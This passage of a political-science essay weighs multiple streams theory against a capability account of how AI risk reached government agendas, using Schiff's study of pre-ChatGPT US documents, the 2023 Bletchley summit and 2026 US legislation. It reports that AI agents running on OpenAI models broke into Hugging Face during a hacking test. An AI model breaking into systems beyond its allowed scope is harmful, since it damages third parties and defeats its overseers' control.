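Two cases can support only modest conclusions. A condition that has no effect on the result but is present in half of all cases will still be present in the success and absent in the failure one time in four. A condition that fully decided the result would fit this pattern every time, so the likelihood ratio is at most 4. Feasible experiments, recognised experts and a willing funder all fit the pattern, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

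Other explanations also fit. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six somewhat similar episodes in which scientists or companies restrained themselves. Besides obvious risks and respected scientists, the factors it lists include a small field, the support of gatekeepers such as journals, and a government that looks likely to step in. All of these were present for the biologists of 1974. To separate the explanations, researchers would need cases with only some of these factors, such as a danger that was already feasible but that only outsiders warned about.

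In 2005, AI risk resembled nanotechnology on nearly every line of the table. It had advocates and a small organisation, but it had little standing among scientists and no workable methods, and nobody thought the machines could escape control. By 2023 it looked more like recombinant DNA, and most of the change had happened within about ten years.

### American policy documents before ChatGPT

The fullest application of multiple streams theory to AI policy covers the period just before governments took up AI risk. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed the documents that the US government listed on its AI website as the main statements of federal strategy. He excluded a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI from the 66 dated 2016 to 2020, and read the remaining 63, about 2,300 pages.

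Schiff labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, focusing events, indicators and stakeholders they mentioned. He sorted most of the labels into three types. "Traditional" labels concern economic growth, national competition and technical progress, and "transformative" ones concern social and ethical goals. Labels such as privacy and trust are "hybrid", because officials often treated them as ways to get more people to use AI. He did all the coding himself, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed.

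| What Schiff counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Documents that discuss ethics at some point | 57 of 63 |
| Documents in which ethics is the main theme | 12 of 63 |
| Documents in which innovation is the main theme | 40 of 63 |
| Mentions of focusing events that are traditional | Nearly 96% of 274 |
| Mentions of indicators that are traditional | 84% of 294 |
| Documents that mention a transformative focusing event | 10 of 63 |

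Officials discussed ethics in almost all the documents but rarely connected it to actual events. Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, biased hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars had all been in the news, but officials mentioned very few of them. They hardly mentioned the warnings of Hawking and Musk either. The problem they raised most often was the need to realise AI's benefits.

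However, the 96% does not measure neglect of AI risk, because Schiff put expert concerns in the traditional group, along with victories at games and technical advances. If an official had cited a scientist's warning about losing control of AI, it would have counted towards the 96%. Schiff's comment that such warnings were hardly present is therefore better evidence of neglect than the percentage.

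Schiff offers two explanations from multiple streams theory. Officials may have found some ethical proposals, such as measures against inequality, unacceptable, or may have thought them technically unworkable. He has good evidence that workability mattered. A 2019 document from the Commerce Department and its standards agency reported broad agreement that AI standards should cover ethics, but added that "it is not clear how that should be done". An official wrote this before the outcome was known, and it directly describes the lack of a workable method.

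The study still doesn't test the theory. Schiff adds that a lack of skilled entrepreneurs, a failure to join the streams or the balance of political interests could also explain his findings. Together with the two explanations he prefers, these cover nearly every part of the theory. All the documents come from one government over five years, and he has no comparison case in which the missing part was present. His predictions compare two styles of innovation policy, so they could not have shown that multiple streams theory was wrong. He acknowledges these limits and calls for research using interviews, hearings and longer periods.

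His counts are more useful as a record of what officials had available before ChatGPT. The solutions in the documents include risk assessments, standards, monitoring and reporting. Governments later considered many measures of these kinds for advanced AI, which mildly supports Kingdon's claim that solutions come first. The documents also contain detailed plans for involving experts from government and industry, so governments wanted advice on AI well before 2023, though mostly on how to build and use it.

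### The British summit of 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, which was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Governments with very different politics had taken up the danger within a year of ChatGPT's release, as the capability account predicts. But signing required little of them, and the account doesn't explain why Britain organised the meeting. Multiple streams theory offers a partial explanation, since Sunak wanted a leading role for his country, but historians will need the government's papers to show that he also had a prepared proposal.

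### What happened after July 2026

Events in the United States in 2026 provide something close to an advance test of multiple streams theory, because its explicit hypotheses already existed and could not have been written to fit them. But nobody appears to have registered predictions for that year, so an analyst can still choose afterwards which events to count.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, and the break-in began while the company was testing the models' hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The break-in was a focusing event by any definition, and politicians in every part of the country learned of it at about the same time.

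Dates rule out several supposed effects.

| Date | Where | What happened | Could the attack have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California | The governor signs a law on advanced AI | No |
| 2 June 2026 | White House | Trump orders a voluntary scheme for testing models before release | No |
| June 2026 | House of Representatives | Two members circulate a draft bill on advanced AI | No |
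| 6 July 2026 | Illinois | The governor signs the state's AI law | No |
| 23 July 2026 | House | Two members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Yes |
| 29 September 2026 | White House | Trump and six company heads sign a voluntary accord | Possibly |
| 10 November 2026 | House | Two members introduce a bill for compulsory testing | Possibly |
| 19 November 2026 | House | Members found a group on AI safety | Yes |

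Illinois acted five days before the attack began, so its law can't be a response to it. Both state laws show that some politicians did not need a disaster to act.

The clearest response came from the House. Baeza Garcia (2026), in "House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack", reported a proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and keep the ability to stop their systems. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

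The bill fits the attack poorly. It applies to incidents outside "structured testing" and to systems that a company offers to others, but this break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure and a week after Hugging Face first reported the intrusion. Because the bill is detailed, appeared so fast and may not cover the event that prompted it, it looks as if the remedy was devised before the problem arose, as Kingdon described. Hurried drafting could produce the same mismatch. An earlier draft in the sponsors' files would settle the matter. Until someone finds one, the likelihood ratio in favour of Kingdon's order is perhaps 2.

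Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, gives firmer evidence because the proposal definitely came before the attack. The bill, which would regulate the developers of advanced AI, grew out of the draft that its sponsors had circulated in June. This supports Kingdon's account of how politicians used the attack. It does not show how AI risk first reached them, because governments had been discussing it since 2023.

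The White House, by contrast, preferred voluntary measures both in June, before the attack, and in September, after it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Trump's June order let developers give the government early access to their models and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. The accord of 29 September was also voluntary. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that its main measures were internal and external auditors to assess safety, and that Trump resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

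Multiple streams theory correctly predicts that the same event will have different effects where the politics differ, but so does almost any theory in which politicians have preferences. Its more specific claim is that a policy entrepreneur must join a prepared proposal to the problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a plausible candidate. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and seventeen days later he signed an accord that provided for outside auditors. Drafts showing that officials took the idea from him or his staff would be good evidence for the theory. The short interval alone is weak evidence, because proposals for auditing AI were already common.

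Other events besides the attack are also possible causes. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. The sources were anonymous, but if they were right, an insider's warning moved these senators more than the break-in did, which fits Haas's theory better than it fits the capability account.

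In November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, founded a group on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes their press release, which cites the July attack and lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the dangers. Politicians who want to pass a law have good reason to link it to a famous event, so the release is better evidence of how they presented the danger than of what had persuaded them.

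### What the capability account predicts for 2026

If attention follows what machines can do, it should have risen after July in every institution that learned of the attack, whichever party was in charge. The evidence from Washington fits this well, since a Republican president who opposed regulation and Democrats who wanted it both took up the subject within three months. Nothing in the account implies that the measures would be compulsory or voluntary, so the difference between the House bills and the White House accord does not count against it.

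The state laws are harder to explain by capability. The same AI systems were available in all fifty states, but California and Illinois legislated before July and many others did not. Capability may explain why states began to consider such laws in these years, but it can't explain which ones went first. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 in favour of an account that includes state politics seems reasonable. A higher ratio would require a full count of the states, since California and Illinois were noticed because they had acted.

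AI risk was on the federal agenda under both parties, but the law that followed varied. An analyst who counts the lack of a federal law as a success for multiple streams theory has switched from explaining attention to explaining decisions, and Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer advised keeping the two separate.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This changed the politics but not the technology. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict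 data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than losing control of AI.

A change of majority counts as a policy window under Herweg and colleagues' definition, but a divided government may still block a law. At the end of November, the Kill Switch bill was still in committee. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own powers.

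The states offer a better test for 2027, because Democrats took full control of six more states. If the strict version of multiple streams theory is right, the new majorities should pass laws on advanced AI mainly where a legislator had sponsored a bill before the election. If party alone matters, they should pass such laws about as often where no bill existed. If capability alone matters, these six states should be no more likely to pass them than states where control did not change. Six states are too few for a firm answer, but a researcher can list the earlier bills and their sponsors now, before any of the new legislatures votes.
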